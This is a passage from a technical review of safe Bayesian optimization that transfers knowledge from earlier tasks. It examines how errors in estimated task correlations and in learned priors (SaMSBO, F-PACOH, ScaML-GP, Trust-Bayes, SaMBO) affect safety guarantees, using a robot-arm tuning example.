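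Readings of a GP at neighbouring settings are also partly redundant, because their values are similar. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore replace N with an effective number, which is at most the ratio of the range's width to the lengthscale, raised to the power of the number of tuned parameters. For one gain and a range ten lengthscales wide, this gives at most ten effective comparisons and a standard error of at least 0.21 at r = 0.5, however many trials the arm runs. The formula is an approximation for noisy data. With noise-free readings at shared settings, even the small differences between neighbours could be compared across the tasks, so every reading would count in full. Readings taken at different settings in the two tasks are less informative than readings at shared settings, because a source reading one lengthscale away from a target reading has a correlation of only 0.61r with it.

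The first trials of a safe search are so close together that they provide only about as much information as one or two comparisons between the arms. Yet the algorithm uses the correlation fitted to these trials to determine which distant gains it may try.

Hvarfner and colleagues measured the effect with two sources whose true correlation with the target was 0.8, using five target readings and four from each source. In one run the estimates were 1.00 and −0.95. Across 25 runs, wrong signs and values stuck at 1 or −1 were common. They studied ordinary optimization, where such estimates waste trials. In a safety model, both would be dangerous:

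- An estimate of 1.00 makes the model treat the old arm's readings as if they came from the new one. A gain where the old arm was barely safe, with h = 0.1, is certified without any margin. If r is really 0.8, the chance of a violation there is 45%.
- An estimate of −0.95 turns the old arm's failures into evidence of safety. Where the old arm returned h = −1.2, the model predicts 1.14 for the new arm, with a lower bound of 0.52. The real chance of a violation is 95%.

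### Three remedies and where they stop working

Hvarfner and colleagues propose three changes, already familiar to specialists. The first is to treat each task's mean and scale as GP parameters and fit them jointly with the others, instead of treating rough estimates of them as exact. The second is to forbid negative correlations between tasks, on the argument that nobody would knowingly reuse data from a task that behaves in the opposite way. The third is to run some target trials at settings already measured on the source task.

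They tested the third remedy on two standard functions, with eight target readings, eight readings from each source and a true correlation of 0.8. Each row of the table covers ten runs.

| Function | Target readings at source settings | Average estimate | Runs with a wrong sign | Runs within 0.2 of the truth | Runs stuck at 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 0 of 8 | 0.11 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
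| Ackley, 5 inputs | 4 of 8 | 0.47 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 8 of 8 | 0.62 | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 0 of 8 | 0.15 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 4 of 8 | 0.43 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 8 of 8 | 0.49 | 30% | 50% | 10% |

A run counts as having a wrong sign if the estimate for at least one source is negative. Guessing both signs at random would produce this 75% of the time, so without shared settings the data hardly constrained the sign. Sharing every setting helped a great deal, but about half of the runs still missed the true value by more than 0.2. Even an error below 0.2 may be too large for safety. With a true value of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.9, the algorithm would accept the gain from the first example as safe, although its lower bound under the true value is −0.24.

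Testing both tasks at the same settings is easy when the source is a simulator, because the engineer can simulate every gain that the real arm has tried. It is harder when the source is old records, because the new arm can repeat only the old gains that are already in its safe set, and these are usually close together.

The sign restriction stops the model from treating failures as evidence of safety, but its correlation estimates can still be too high. When Hvarfner and colleagues added an unrelated source to a neural-network tuning problem, the restricted model's estimates clustered near 0 and 1. In a safety model, a correlation of 1 with an unrelated machine is the worst error. An engineer could guard against it by capping r, for instance at 0.9. With that cap, the source could certify a gain by itself only if its h were at least 0.97.

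The gains in ordinary optimization were modest. On five synthetic functions, the sources were exact copies up to scale and offset, yet transfer at best matched a GP without source data. The textbook multi-task GP did worse than that GP on the Hartmann functions, where transfer should have been easiest. The first remedy closed the gap there, and the sign restriction made the model more reliable from run to run, but it stayed behind on the Ackley and Levy functions. The repaired models ranked ahead of the GP without source data on seven neural-network tuning problems with two well-correlated sources. On three tuning tasks whose sources were not simple copies, no method was best throughout. Sharing settings had no consistent effect on the optimization result, probably because repeating a setting explores nothing new.

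Hvarfner and colleagues leave open when a user should not transfer information from another task at all. An ordinary search can try a doubtful source and lose only a few trials. For a safe search, whether to transfer is the most important decision, and the algorithm has to make it at the start, when the correlation estimate is least reliable.

### A bound that covers many correlations

If the data cannot determine r, the safety check can allow for every plausible value. Capone and colleagues did this for the lengthscale with the error bound described earlier, which uses the standard deviation for the shortest plausible lengthscale. The theoretical multiplier was impractically large, so in their tests they instead used intervals of 1.4 standard deviations on each side for every method. If the model is right, about 16% of values should fall outside these intervals.

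| Data | Readings | Shortest plausible lengthscale | Single fitted lengthscale | Average over lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| House prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | Not run |

The cautious lengthscale helped in every case, and the improvement on the robot data was very large. The test inflates all the miss rates because it compares noisy readings with intervals for the underlying function. On the house prices, the robust intervals still missed more than a third of the values at 450 readings, so a cautious lengthscale does not ensure calibration.

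Lübsen and colleagues extended the idea to unknown correlations with SaMSBO, the safe multi-task method mentioned earlier. It treats the whole correlation matrix Σ as uncertain and works as follows:

1. The user chooses a prior distribution over correlation matrices.
2. After each round, the algorithm draws many matrices from the posterior, in proportion to how well they fit the prior and the readings. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method.
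3. From these samples it finds two matrices, Σ′ and Σ″, that mark out a region holding at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability.
4. It computes the GP's standard deviation with Σ′ and widens the confidence bound enough to cover every matrix in the region.

To compare two matrices, let Λ(Σ₁, Σ₂) be the largest eigenvalue of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂. This eigenvalue limits how much larger the posterior variance can be under Σ₂ than under Σ₁. The region contains every Σ for which Λ(Σ′, Σ) is at most Λ(Σ′, Σ″).

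The guarantee, Theorem 4 in the paper, assumes that the true functions are a sample from a multi-task GP whose correlation matrix is itself drawn from the user's prior. It also assumes that for each fixed Σ there is a known multiplier β(Σ) with which the ordinary confidence band fails with probability at most α. Then, for a posterior mean computed with any matrix Σ₀ in the region,

$$|f(x) - \mu_{\Sigma_0}(x)| \le \left(\gamma \max_{\Sigma}\beta(\Sigma) + \lambda\,\frac{2\lVert \mathbf{y}\rVert}{s}\right)\sigma_{\Sigma'}(x)$$

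holds for all tasks and settings at once, with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α). The maximum runs over the region, **y** contains the readings from all tasks and s is the noise standard deviation. The factors must satisfy

$$\gamma^2 \ge \Lambda(\Sigma',\Sigma''), \qquad \lambda^2 \ge \max_{\Sigma}\Lambda(\Sigma,\Sigma')$$

The factor γ accounts for the change in the standard deviation from one correlation matrix to another, and the term with λ accounts for the change in the posterior mean. Lübsen and colleagues corrected the definition of λ in a later version of the paper because the original compared the wrong pair of matrices.

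With two tasks the matrices reduce to a single number, and the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 + r and 1 − r. Let Σ′ have r = 0.5 and Σ″ have r = 0.9. The region then covers correlations from 0.37 to 0.9, γ is 1.13 and λ is 2.24. Using γ alone, with β = 2, the lower bound at the gain where the old arm returned 1.2 is

$$0.6 - 2 \times 1.13 \times 0.87 \approx -1.35$$

The algorithm excludes the gain, which is correct if r is 0.5. Because r is unknown, it would also exclude the gain if r were 0.9, when exclusion would be unnecessary.

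The λ term makes the bound far wider, as the corresponding term does in the bound for unknown lengthscales. With s = 0.1, a single source reading of 1.2 raises the multiplier from 2.3 to 56, and the lower bound falls to about −48. If the new arm then runs at that gain and returns h = 1, the lower bound there is still about −6.

### The laser synchronization test

Lübsen and colleagues tested SaMSBO on a simulation of equipment at the European XFEL, a particle accelerator near Hamburg that produces extremely short X-ray flashes. These are useful only if they are precisely timed relative to other laser pulses. *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how lasers and length-stabilized links distribute a timing reference along 3.4 kilometres. Each laser has a controller with proportional and integral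 gains, and the machine time needed to tune them is very expensive.

In the simulation, one model of the system stood in for the real machine and two others served as simulators. The simulators had the same lasers, but the filters that represent vibration, temperature and humidity had random errors. The objective was to keep the size of the timing error low, and a setting was safe if the error's size stayed below 30. Only the "real" task had to be safe. In each round, the algorithm ran one trial on the "real" task and 15 on the simulators.

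The first experiment had two lasers and varied the size of the simulators' errors, with 20 repeats and new random errors each time. SaMSBO found the optimum at every error level, though it needed more trials when the simulators were less accurate. The second experiment had five lasers and simulator errors of up to 10%. SaMSBO found better settings in fewer real trials than a safe search similar to SafeOpt and than the group's earlier algorithm, which searches along one line at a time. Sampling made each round take about twice as long to compute as in ordinary multi-task optimization.

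The theorem does not cover the tested algorithm, in which Lübsen and colleagues set λ to 0. They argue that the theorem's guarantee applies to all tasks, while only the real one needs it. That is a good reason for a smaller λ, but not for 0, because the predicted mean for the real task also depends on the correlation. In the example, the mean is 0.6 for r = 0.5 and 1.08 for r = 0.9. The algorithm uses the cautious matrix Σ′ in the GP, which reduces the problem when source readings indicate safety, but when they indicate danger, a low correlation gives them less weight.

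They also fixed the multiplier at 2 standard deviations (β = 4 in the paper, which puts β under a square root). Finally, they adjusted the remaining parameters until the search without simulators was safe. Tuning this way on a real machine would risk the violations that the method should prevent. It also means that the experiment does not test what happens when the lengthscale and the correlation are both wrong. Fiedler and colleagues criticised SafeOpt implementations for the same gap between the proof and the code.

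The results are good evidence that simulators speed up the search, but they give little evidence on whether the robust bound prevents violations. Lübsen and colleagues report how good the settings were but not how many trials were unsafe, and the two rival methods had no simulator data. A comparison with a multi-task GP that uses a single fitted correlation would have shown what the sampling and the factor γ contribute to safety.

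### What the prior over correlations decides

With few readings, the region of plausible correlations depends heavily on the user's prior. Lübsen and colleagues use the Lewandowski–Kurowicka–Joe distribution, which has one shape parameter η. For two tasks with correlation r, its density is proportional to (1 − r²)^(η−1). All correlations are equally likely when η = 1, while lower values favour correlations near 1 or −1 and higher values favour correlations near 0.

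Suppose both arms have run at the same four gains, which are so far apart that each arm's readings are independent of one another. The readings are noise-free and of typical size, and the sample correlation between the two arms is 0.8. The next table gives the posterior for r under three choices of η, with negative correlations ruled out. The last column gives the probability that r exceeds 0.857, the value needed to certify the gain in the first example.

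| η | Median of r | Value that r exceeds with 95% probability | Probability that r is above 0.857 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.1% |

Given the same four pairs of readings, a high correlation is 150 times more probable under the first prior than under the last. All three regions include low correlations, so a check that covers 95% of the posterior would reject the gain in every case. The choice of prior matters more if the user covers a smaller share of the posterior, or picks a prior concentrated on high correlations because the two machines seem obviously similar. With a prior that puts almost no weight below 0.85, the check would certify the gain almost regardless of the data. As with the lengthscale, the cautious choice makes the source less useful.

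The theorem's probability of (1 − δ)(1 − α) is an average over machines whose correlations follow the prior. If the prior is too optimistic for the machines a company actually builds, the guarantee does not apply to them, although the algorithm's reported confidence would be the same.

A cautious prior on r also does not help if the two arms differ only at high gains. A separable model uses a single r for the whole range of gains, so every safe trial at a low gain raises the estimate of r, and enough of them will outweigh any prior that does not exclude high values.

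The approach so far is Bayesian because it treats the unknown function and the correlation as random draws from a prior. The frequentist alternative treats the function as fixed and assumes a bound B on its RKHS norm, as SafeOpt's original guarantee does. Capone and colleagues chose the Bayesian approach because they saw no straightforward way to narrow down the plausible parameters in the frequentist one. *An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen and Eichler, 2025) covers both. It also models the links between sources with an unknown correlation matrix, and it scales the error bounds according to an estimated confidence interval so that the search continues to meet its constraints.

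One result from the SaMSBO paper indicates how much larger the norm bound B must be in a frequentist version to allow for a wrong correlation. Changing the assumed correlation matrix increases the squared norm of a fixed function by at most a factor of Λ. If the true r is 0.5 and the user assumes 0.9, the norm can be up to 2.2 times the B that was right for 0.5. At an assumed 0.99 the factor is 7, and at exactly 1 no finite bound is enough. A larger B can therefore cover the error as long as the assumed r stays below 1, which is another reason to cap the assumed r. A squared exponential lengthscale that is too long is more damaging, because even a small error can make the norm infinite.

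The correlation can also come from other data, as when Castell Blasco and Bouton compared antennas on a different parameter. They use a single number for the correlation and leave measures that account for its uncertainty to future work. They expect a misleading antenna's influence to fade quickly as real trials accumulate. That is reasonable for the speed of the search but less reassuring for safety, because the first trials rely on the borrowed data.

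Sutter and colleagues use more data, from earlier projects in which people eventually measured both the cheap sources and the real target. A neural network turns each task's description into a vector, and the kernel treats tasks with similar vectors as similar. In one chemistry benchmark, the description is a short text about a class of molecules, which a language model converts into numbers. The additional data improved the search on several benchmarks, none of which had a safety constraint. For the robot arm, the equivalent data would be records of every earlier change of model, with the vibration of the old and new arms at the same gains. A company with ten such pairs could see how often r fell below 0.857 and would no longer have to guess η.

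## Learning a prior from many earlier tasks

A robot company may have tuning records for twenty earlier arms. A multi-task GP could link each of them to a new arm, but it would have to estimate a separate correlation for each, and a few readings from the new arm are barely enough to estimate one. Meta-learning avoids this by treating all the arms, old and new, as draws from one distribution of tasks and fitting the GP's prior to all the records together. The learned mean describes how arms usually behave, and the learned kernel describes how much they differ.

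*Transfer Bayesian Meta-learning via Weighted Free Energy Minimization* (2021) states the standard assumption that every task, including the new one, is drawn independently from the same "task environment".

Once the fit is complete, the algorithm no longer needs the records. It runs an ordinary safe search with the mean m_θ(x) and the kernel k_θ(x, x′), where θ stands for all the fitted parameters. Both often contain neural networks. A common form, the deep kernel, passes each gain through a network Φ_θ and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs:

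$$k_\theta(x,x') = k\big(\Phi_\theta(x), \Phi_\theta(x')\big)$$

Such a kernel can let h vary slowly at low gains and quickly around a resonance, which a kernel with a single lengthscale cannot do. The records of twenty arms can reveal the resonance if some of them include it, whereas safe readings from the new arm would not reveal it in time.

### Averaging over the earlier tasks

The simplest learned prior needs no neural network. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, start from n earlier tasks that all have a reading at every setting on a fixed list. Their prior mean is the average over the tasks, and their kernel is the sample covariance:

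$$\hat m(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(x), \qquad \hat k(x,x') = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i(x)-\hat m(x)\big)\big(y_i(x')-\hat m(x')\big)$$

For a continuous range, they assume a known set of basis functions and estimate the distribution of their weights in the same way. When the kernel is estimated, the usual posterior formula gives variances that are too small on average, so they multiply the variance after t trials by (n − 1)/(n − t − 1), where n is the number of earlier tasks. With 20 earlier tasks and 10 trials, the factor is 2.1. Without this correction, the intervals would be about 31% too narrow.

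Their theorem covers ordinary optimization, and it is unusual in that the user supplies neither the mean nor the form of the kernel. It applies to a run of t trials if

$$n \ge 4\ln\frac{6}{\delta} + t + 2$$

For 20 trials and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 42 earlier tasks. It bounds the gap between the best value found and the true maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. As tasks and trials increase, the bound falls towards a level that depends on the measurement noise. In a simulated robotics test with up to 1,800 earlier planning problems, the method chose among 162 ways of grasping an object. It did poorly with 1% of the training data, but with more it clearly beat a GP with a squared exponential kernel.

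This gap is called the simple regret. It depends only on the best trial, so a bound on it gives no protection against unsafe trials. If 19 of 20 gains shook the arm violently and the last one was perfect, the simple regret would be 0. The total regret counts every trial, but it measures only how far each one fell short of the best value, not whether h fell below 0.

An optimizer without safety constraints mainly needs its upper confidence bound to hold at the best setting, whereas a safe search needs its lower bound to hold at every setting it tries. Because a safe search admits settings whose estimated lower bounds are high, it tends to select those where estimation error raised the bound.

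An estimated prior can require a large safety margin. With 42 earlier tasks and δ = 0.05, the theorem's multiplier is 8.6 at the first trial and 24 at the twentieth. With 1,000 tasks it stays near 3.5. If an engineer used these values as β in a safety check, with a learned mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the lower bound before any trial would be −1.6 with 42 tasks and −0.04 with 1,000, so the check would not certify any gain as safe in either case.

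Using β = 2 instead brings back the heuristic multiplier and adds a new error. Suppose h at some gain is normally distributed across arms, and each of n arms gave one noise-free reading there. The table shows how often h for a new arm from the same distribution falls more than two estimated standard deviations below the estimated mean.

| Earlier arms | Chance that h is below the lower bound |
|---|---|
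| 3 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| Exact prior | 2.3% |

These figures apply to a gain that the engineer picks in advance. The real risk is higher because the search tends to pick gains with favourable errors. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, describe the same gap in reinforcement learning, where it remained an open question how to learn the real test task faster while keeping it safe. They propose an algorithm with guarantees for both.

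### How F-PACOH keeps the uncertainty wide

Neural networks make the problem of few tasks worse because they have many parameters. *PACOH* (2020) reports that meta-learning can overfit the earlier tasks so badly that the learned prior does worse on a new task than ordinary learning without one. Its remedy is a hyper-prior that penalizes complex priors. F-PACOH, which Rothfuss, Heyn, Chen and Krause introduced in 2021, applies the penalty directly to the function values that the prior predicts. For n earlier tasks with T readings each, it minimizes

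$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T}\ln p(\mathbf{y}_i \mid X_i,\theta) \;+\; \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{nT}\right)\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_\theta(X),K_\theta(X))\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,K_0(X))\big)\Big]$$

Here X_i and **y**_i are the settings and readings of task i, and K₀ is the kernel matrix of the hyper-prior, which is a plain GP with mean 0.

The first term is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the old readings under the prior. For one task its logarithm is

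$$-\tfrac12(\mathbf y-\mathbf m)^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m) - \tfrac12\ln\det(K+s^2I) - \tfrac{T}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The first part penalizes readings far from the mean relative to the predicted spread, and the second penalizes a wide spread. Together they favour the narrowest prior that still fits the readings. Neither part depends on the prior at gains without readings. A network fitted by likelihood alone could therefore predict h = 2 with a standard deviation of 0.05 at a gain that no arm has tried, and the safe set would include that gain.

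The second term prevents this. During training, the algorithm repeatedly samples a random set of gains X from the whole range, including gains without records. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the learned prior and the hyper-prior at those gains. For a single gain and a hyper-prior with variance 1, the divergence is

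$$\tfrac12\left(\kappa^2 + m^2 - 1 - \ln\kappa^2\right)$$

The penalty is 4.5 for the overconfident prediction above and 0 only for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Where no readings favour a different prior, the optimal solution is the hyper-prior itself, which gives a lower bound of −2 for β = 2. Because the penalty is computed over several gains jointly, it also pulls the learned correlations towards those of the hyper-prior.

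The weight in front of the penalty determines how many earlier tasks it takes to overrule the hyper-prior. Consider a single gain at which each arm has one noise-free reading, and suppose the readings average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Minimizing the formula gives these priors:

| Earlier arms | Weight | Learned mean | Learned standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
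| 4 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.51 | −0.19 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With four arms, we cannot certify the gain from the prior before a trial because of the penalty. Without it, the same four readings would be enough. The number of tasks matters much more than the number of readings, because 1/(nT) is small compared with 1/√n once each task has more than a few readings. For example, a thousand readings from three arms still leave a weight of 0.58.

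Rothfuss et al. report that F-PACOH's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. In their Bayesian optimization benchmarks, F-PACOH significantly outperformed all the other meta-learners and the standard baselines. Those benchmarks had no safety constraint, so they are better evidence for calibration on average than for any claim about unsafe trials.

A safe search judges safety from the records from earlier tasks where they are plentiful, and from the hyper-prior elsewhere. The user chooses the hyper-prior's lengthscale and variance, and either can be wrong in the ways described earlier. The engine test in which the meta-learned prior led to many unsafe trials may be an example. It had only one earlier task, the case in which the formula gives the penalty its greatest weight, but the pull towards a plain GP was apparently still not enough. SaMBO, the safe search method that Rothfuss and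 colleagues built on F-PACOH, checks calibration on the earlier tasks before relying on the prior.

### Combining separate models of the earlier tasks

F-PACOH compresses all the records into one set of parameters, which works best with many tasks. For scarcer data, Tighineanu, Grossberger and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Meta-Learning with Gaussian Processes*, developed ScaML-GP. It fits a separate GP to each earlier task and builds the new task's prior as a weighted sum:

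$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mu_i(x), \qquad k(x,x') = k_{\text{res}}(x,x') + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2\,\Sigma_i(x,x')$$

μ_i and Σ_i are the posterior mean and covariance for earlier task i, and k_res is the kernel of a residual that no earlier task explains. With one earlier task and w = 1, this is the hierarchical model described earlier for a single source.

The formula follows from a multi-task GP if the earlier tasks are uncorrelated with one another in the prior and the new task is the residual plus a weighted sum of functions, each perfectly correlated with one earlier task. If readings from the new task are also assumed not to change the models of the earlier tasks, each of those models needs to be fitted only once, and the computation grows linearly with the number of earlier tasks.

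ScaML-GP was tested on problems without safety constraints. It had the lowest final regret, or close to it, on three standard test functions with 8 or 32 earlier tasks. It was also competitive at every stage on nearly all of the machine-learning tuning problems, while several other meta-learners finished with worse results than a GP that used no earlier data. The exception was a problem with three earlier tasks, where no weighted sum of the old models gave a useful prior.

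If ScaML-GP modelled h, the safety judgement would depend on the weights and the residual variance. The algorithm fits both to readings from the new task, and there are few of these at the start. Suppose one old arm had h = 1.0 at the factory gain and 0.9 at a much higher gain, while a second had 0.8 and −0.3. The new arm's reading at the factory gain is 1.1. All four pairs of weights below reproduce that reading exactly.

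| Weight of arm 1 | Weight of arm 2 | Predicted h at the factory gain | Predicted h at the high gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1.375 | 1.1 | −0.41 |
| 2 | −1.125 | 1.1 | 2.14 |

The last row shows the sign error that also occurs in multi-task GPs, so a safe version would need to forbid the negative weights that ScaML-GP allows. A prior over the weights narrows the choice further, but with only one reading the prior largely determines whether the high gain is in the safe set. A large residual variance protects more dependably because it widens the interval whatever the weights are.

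### Fitting the prior to a coverage target

A high likelihood does not ensure that a prior's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, propose Trust-Bayes, which maximizes the likelihood on the condition that the intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, both before any reading from the new task and after a small number of readings. The condition before any reading matters most for a safe search with an informative prior, because the first trials depend on it.

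Trust-Bayes sets aside E readings from each earlier task and measures the share Ĉ that falls inside the intervals. It then subtracts a margin for the limited number of tasks and readings, and requires that, for some γ between 0 and 0.5,

$$(1-2\gamma)\left(\hat C - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2nE}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Yuan and Doan trained on 2,000 functions that no GP with the chosen kernel would produce, then tested on 10,000 new ones. With likelihood alone, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 63% before any reading and 71% after 20 readings. With the constraints, they contained 99.6% and 99.9%.

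The low figures come from a kernel that did not fit, not from a lack of tasks, since there were 2,000. Maximizing the likelihood gave intervals that were too narrow for the more variable functions. F-PACOH's penalty would probably have helped little, because its weight for 2,000 tasks is only 0.02. The constrained intervals were much wider than necessary, which in a safety model would shrink the safe set and slow the search.

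The margin also requires more earlier tasks than most robot companies have. Even if the intervals contained every held-out reading, certifying 90% coverage with E = 100 would take about 440 earlier tasks. With twenty arms, the formula can't certify more than about 60%. An engineer could still use the coverage constraint without the margin, but only as a heuristic.

Trust-Bayes controls average coverage over tasks and settings, so the safety judgement depends on the new task being typical and on the search not favouring settings where the intervals fail. *Meta-learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) pursues the same goal by directly minimizing the calibration error on held-out data. It has the same limitation because a low average error does not rule out large errors near the safety limit.

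### Training a policy on simulated functions

Meta-learning can also replace the GP during the search. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, train a neural network that takes the readings so far and returns the next setting to try. The earlier tasks are artificial, so training needs no records from real systems. Each task is a pair of functions drawn from GPs with varied parameters, one to be learned and one for safety, and the network is trained on whole simulated searches of these pairs.

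The network learns to maximize an objective with two parts:

$$-\ln p(\mathbf y) - \sum_{t}\ln\max\big(\gamma,\; P(h(x_t)<0 \mid \text{earlier readings})\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.05$$

The first part rewards readings that are hard to predict and therefore informative. The second penalizes settings that are likely to be unsafe, but ignores differences in risk below 5%.

This penalty has an upper limit. Raising the probability of a violation from 5% to 100% adds ln 20, or 3.0, to the penalty. The first part increases by the same amount when the predicted standard deviation of a reading is 20 times larger. SafeOpt does not allow this trade-off because its safe set is a hard limit. In practice, noise usually keeps the predicted standard deviation from varying that much, so the penalty should outweigh the gain most of the time.

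The results fit that expectation. On two test functions and three engineering datasets with up to seven inputs, more than 95% of the network's trials were safe. Its final models were about as accurate as those from safe active learning with GPs, though slightly less accurate on two of the five problems. It chose settings 10 to 600 times faster. For the seven-input problem, a fluid system, it took less than 0.1 seconds per trial, compared with 8.4 seconds for a GP method designed for speed.

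This speed is valuable on a test bench that takes readings continuously, but matters little for a robot arm whose trials last 30 seconds. A 5% share of unsafe trials would mean one violation in a run of 20. Li and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee. They add that the guarantees of other methods assume well-chosen GP parameters, which real applications rarely have. That criticism is fair, but a GP gives the engineer a confidence bound to inspect before each trial, while the network returns only a setting.

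The network's safety predictions depend on the simulated functions resembling the real one. The training functions tend to be safe in the centre of the range and unsafe towards its edges, and every simulated search starts with data from the centre. An arm whose factory gain lies at the low end of the range would not match this pattern unless the engineer rescaled the range first. For the fluid system, the researchers also centred the training lengthscales on a plausible value for that system, so the prior still included some knowledge of the target.

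### When the new task is unlike the earlier ones

All these methods assume that the new task resembles the earlier or simulated ones. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), which uses a meta-learned model to control a robot, states that its guarantee requires the model to be able to fit the robot's true dynamics and to have conservative initial uncertainty. Data from earlier tasks can support these conditions only for systems of the same kind.

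A learned prior can be wrong when the payload changes. Suppose all twenty old arms carried up to 2 kilograms, and the learned prior at some high gain has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The lower bound is 0.4, so the algorithm can try this gain at once. The new arm carries 5 kilograms, which lowers its resonance, and its true h at that gain is −0.2. The learned prior gives a value that low a chance of about 3 in 100,000. At the factory gain, the heavier load might only lower h from 1 to 0.9, well within the usual spread.

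More light-load records would make this worse, because F-PACOH's weight depends on the number of earlier tasks and not on their similarity to the new one. With 400 light-load arms instead of 20, the weight would fall to about 0.05 and the prior would be more confident, although the company had learned nothing about heavy loads. An engineer who knows the payload can make it an input to the GP, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with flying speed. The prior can then be uncertain at 5 kilograms, if its lengthscale for payload is not too long.

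Wear changes the task without visibly changing the setup. A learned prior may fit an arm well on delivery, but the arm's bearings loosen over the years and it starts to vibrate at lower gains. If all the records come from new arms, the prior leaves out the variation caused by wear. Adding records from yearly retuning would widen its spread.

Suppose 18 of 20 earlier patients responded to nerve stimulation in one way and two in a qualitatively different way. Intervals that always contain the true response for the first group and never for the second still have 90% coverage on average. A method that requires only 90% average coverage would accept this prior, and every new patient of the rarer type would be at risk.

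The way engineers collected the records can also bias the prior, even when the new arm is a typical draw. Engineers stop raising the gain when an arm begins to shake, so the records at high gains come only from arms that tolerated them. Suppose h at some gain has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 across all arms, so half of them are unsafe there. The safe half has an average h of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A prior fitted to those records puts the chance of a violation at 9%, when it is really 50%. Wang and colleagues allow for missing readings, for example after failed experiments, and fill them in with matrix completion. The standard theory of matrix completion assumes that values go missing at random, which is false when failures cause the gaps. F-PACOH's penalty does not correct the bias either, because there are records at that gain. The company would have to record the failures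 too, at least as the gain at which each arm began to shake.

Readings from the new task can sometimes reveal a mismatch. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2022) computes how probable the first readings are under the learned distribution of tasks and treats improbable readings as a sign that the task comes from outside that distribution. In a safe search, however, the first readings come from near the seed. The heavily loaded arm's reading of 0.9 at the factory gain would easily pass this test, and the prior would still allow the high gain on the next trial.

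## Checking a prior against earlier tasks before using it

A company with records from twenty arms can test a candidate prior before the new arm moves. To replay each old record, an engineer gives the GP the first few readings, has it predict the later ones, and counts how often the later readings fall inside the predicted intervals. The engineer can then reject a lengthscale that would have given overconfident predictions on the old arms, without risk to any machine. Safe Meta-Bayesian Optimization (SaMBO), developed by Rothfuss and colleagues, automates this test. It uses the replay to choose a plain GP, fits a learned prior with that GP as the hyper-prior, and then runs SafeOpt or GoOSE with the learned prior.

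### Calibration frequency and sharpness

Take earlier task i, with T readings, and split its record after reading t. The GP conditions on the first t readings and gives an interval for each later one at a confidence level α. Let Ĉ_α(i,t) be the share of the later readings that fall inside their intervals. The GP passes at that level if the share is at least α. SaMBO repeats this for every earlier task, every split and 20 evenly spaced levels from 0.8 to 1. The calibration frequency is the share of these tests that the GP passes:

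$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{20}\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat C_\alpha(i,t)\ge\alpha\big]$$

A GP can pass every test by making its intervals enormous, so SaMBO also measures sharpness, the average standard deviation at the later settings:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j>t}\sigma(x_{ij}\mid \text{first } t \text{ readings})$$

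A lower s means narrower intervals and a faster search. For the safety function, SaMBO looks for the lengthscale and kernel variance with the lowest s among those with c = 1. For the objective, where overconfidence does not cause violations, c only needs to reach 0.95. Valid intervals should not depend on the order of the readings, so SaMBO runs each record forwards and backwards and averages the results.

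Suppose an old arm's record contains noise-free readings of h = 1 at the factory gain and h = 0.5 at a gain 0.5 higher. The GP has prior mean 0 and kernel variance 1. We condition the GP on the first reading and use it to predict the second.

| | ℓ = 0.5 (true) | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted h | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 80% interval | −0.41 to 1.63 | 0.65 to 1.28 |
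| Levels whose interval contains 0.5 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Calibration frequency | 1 | 0.3 |

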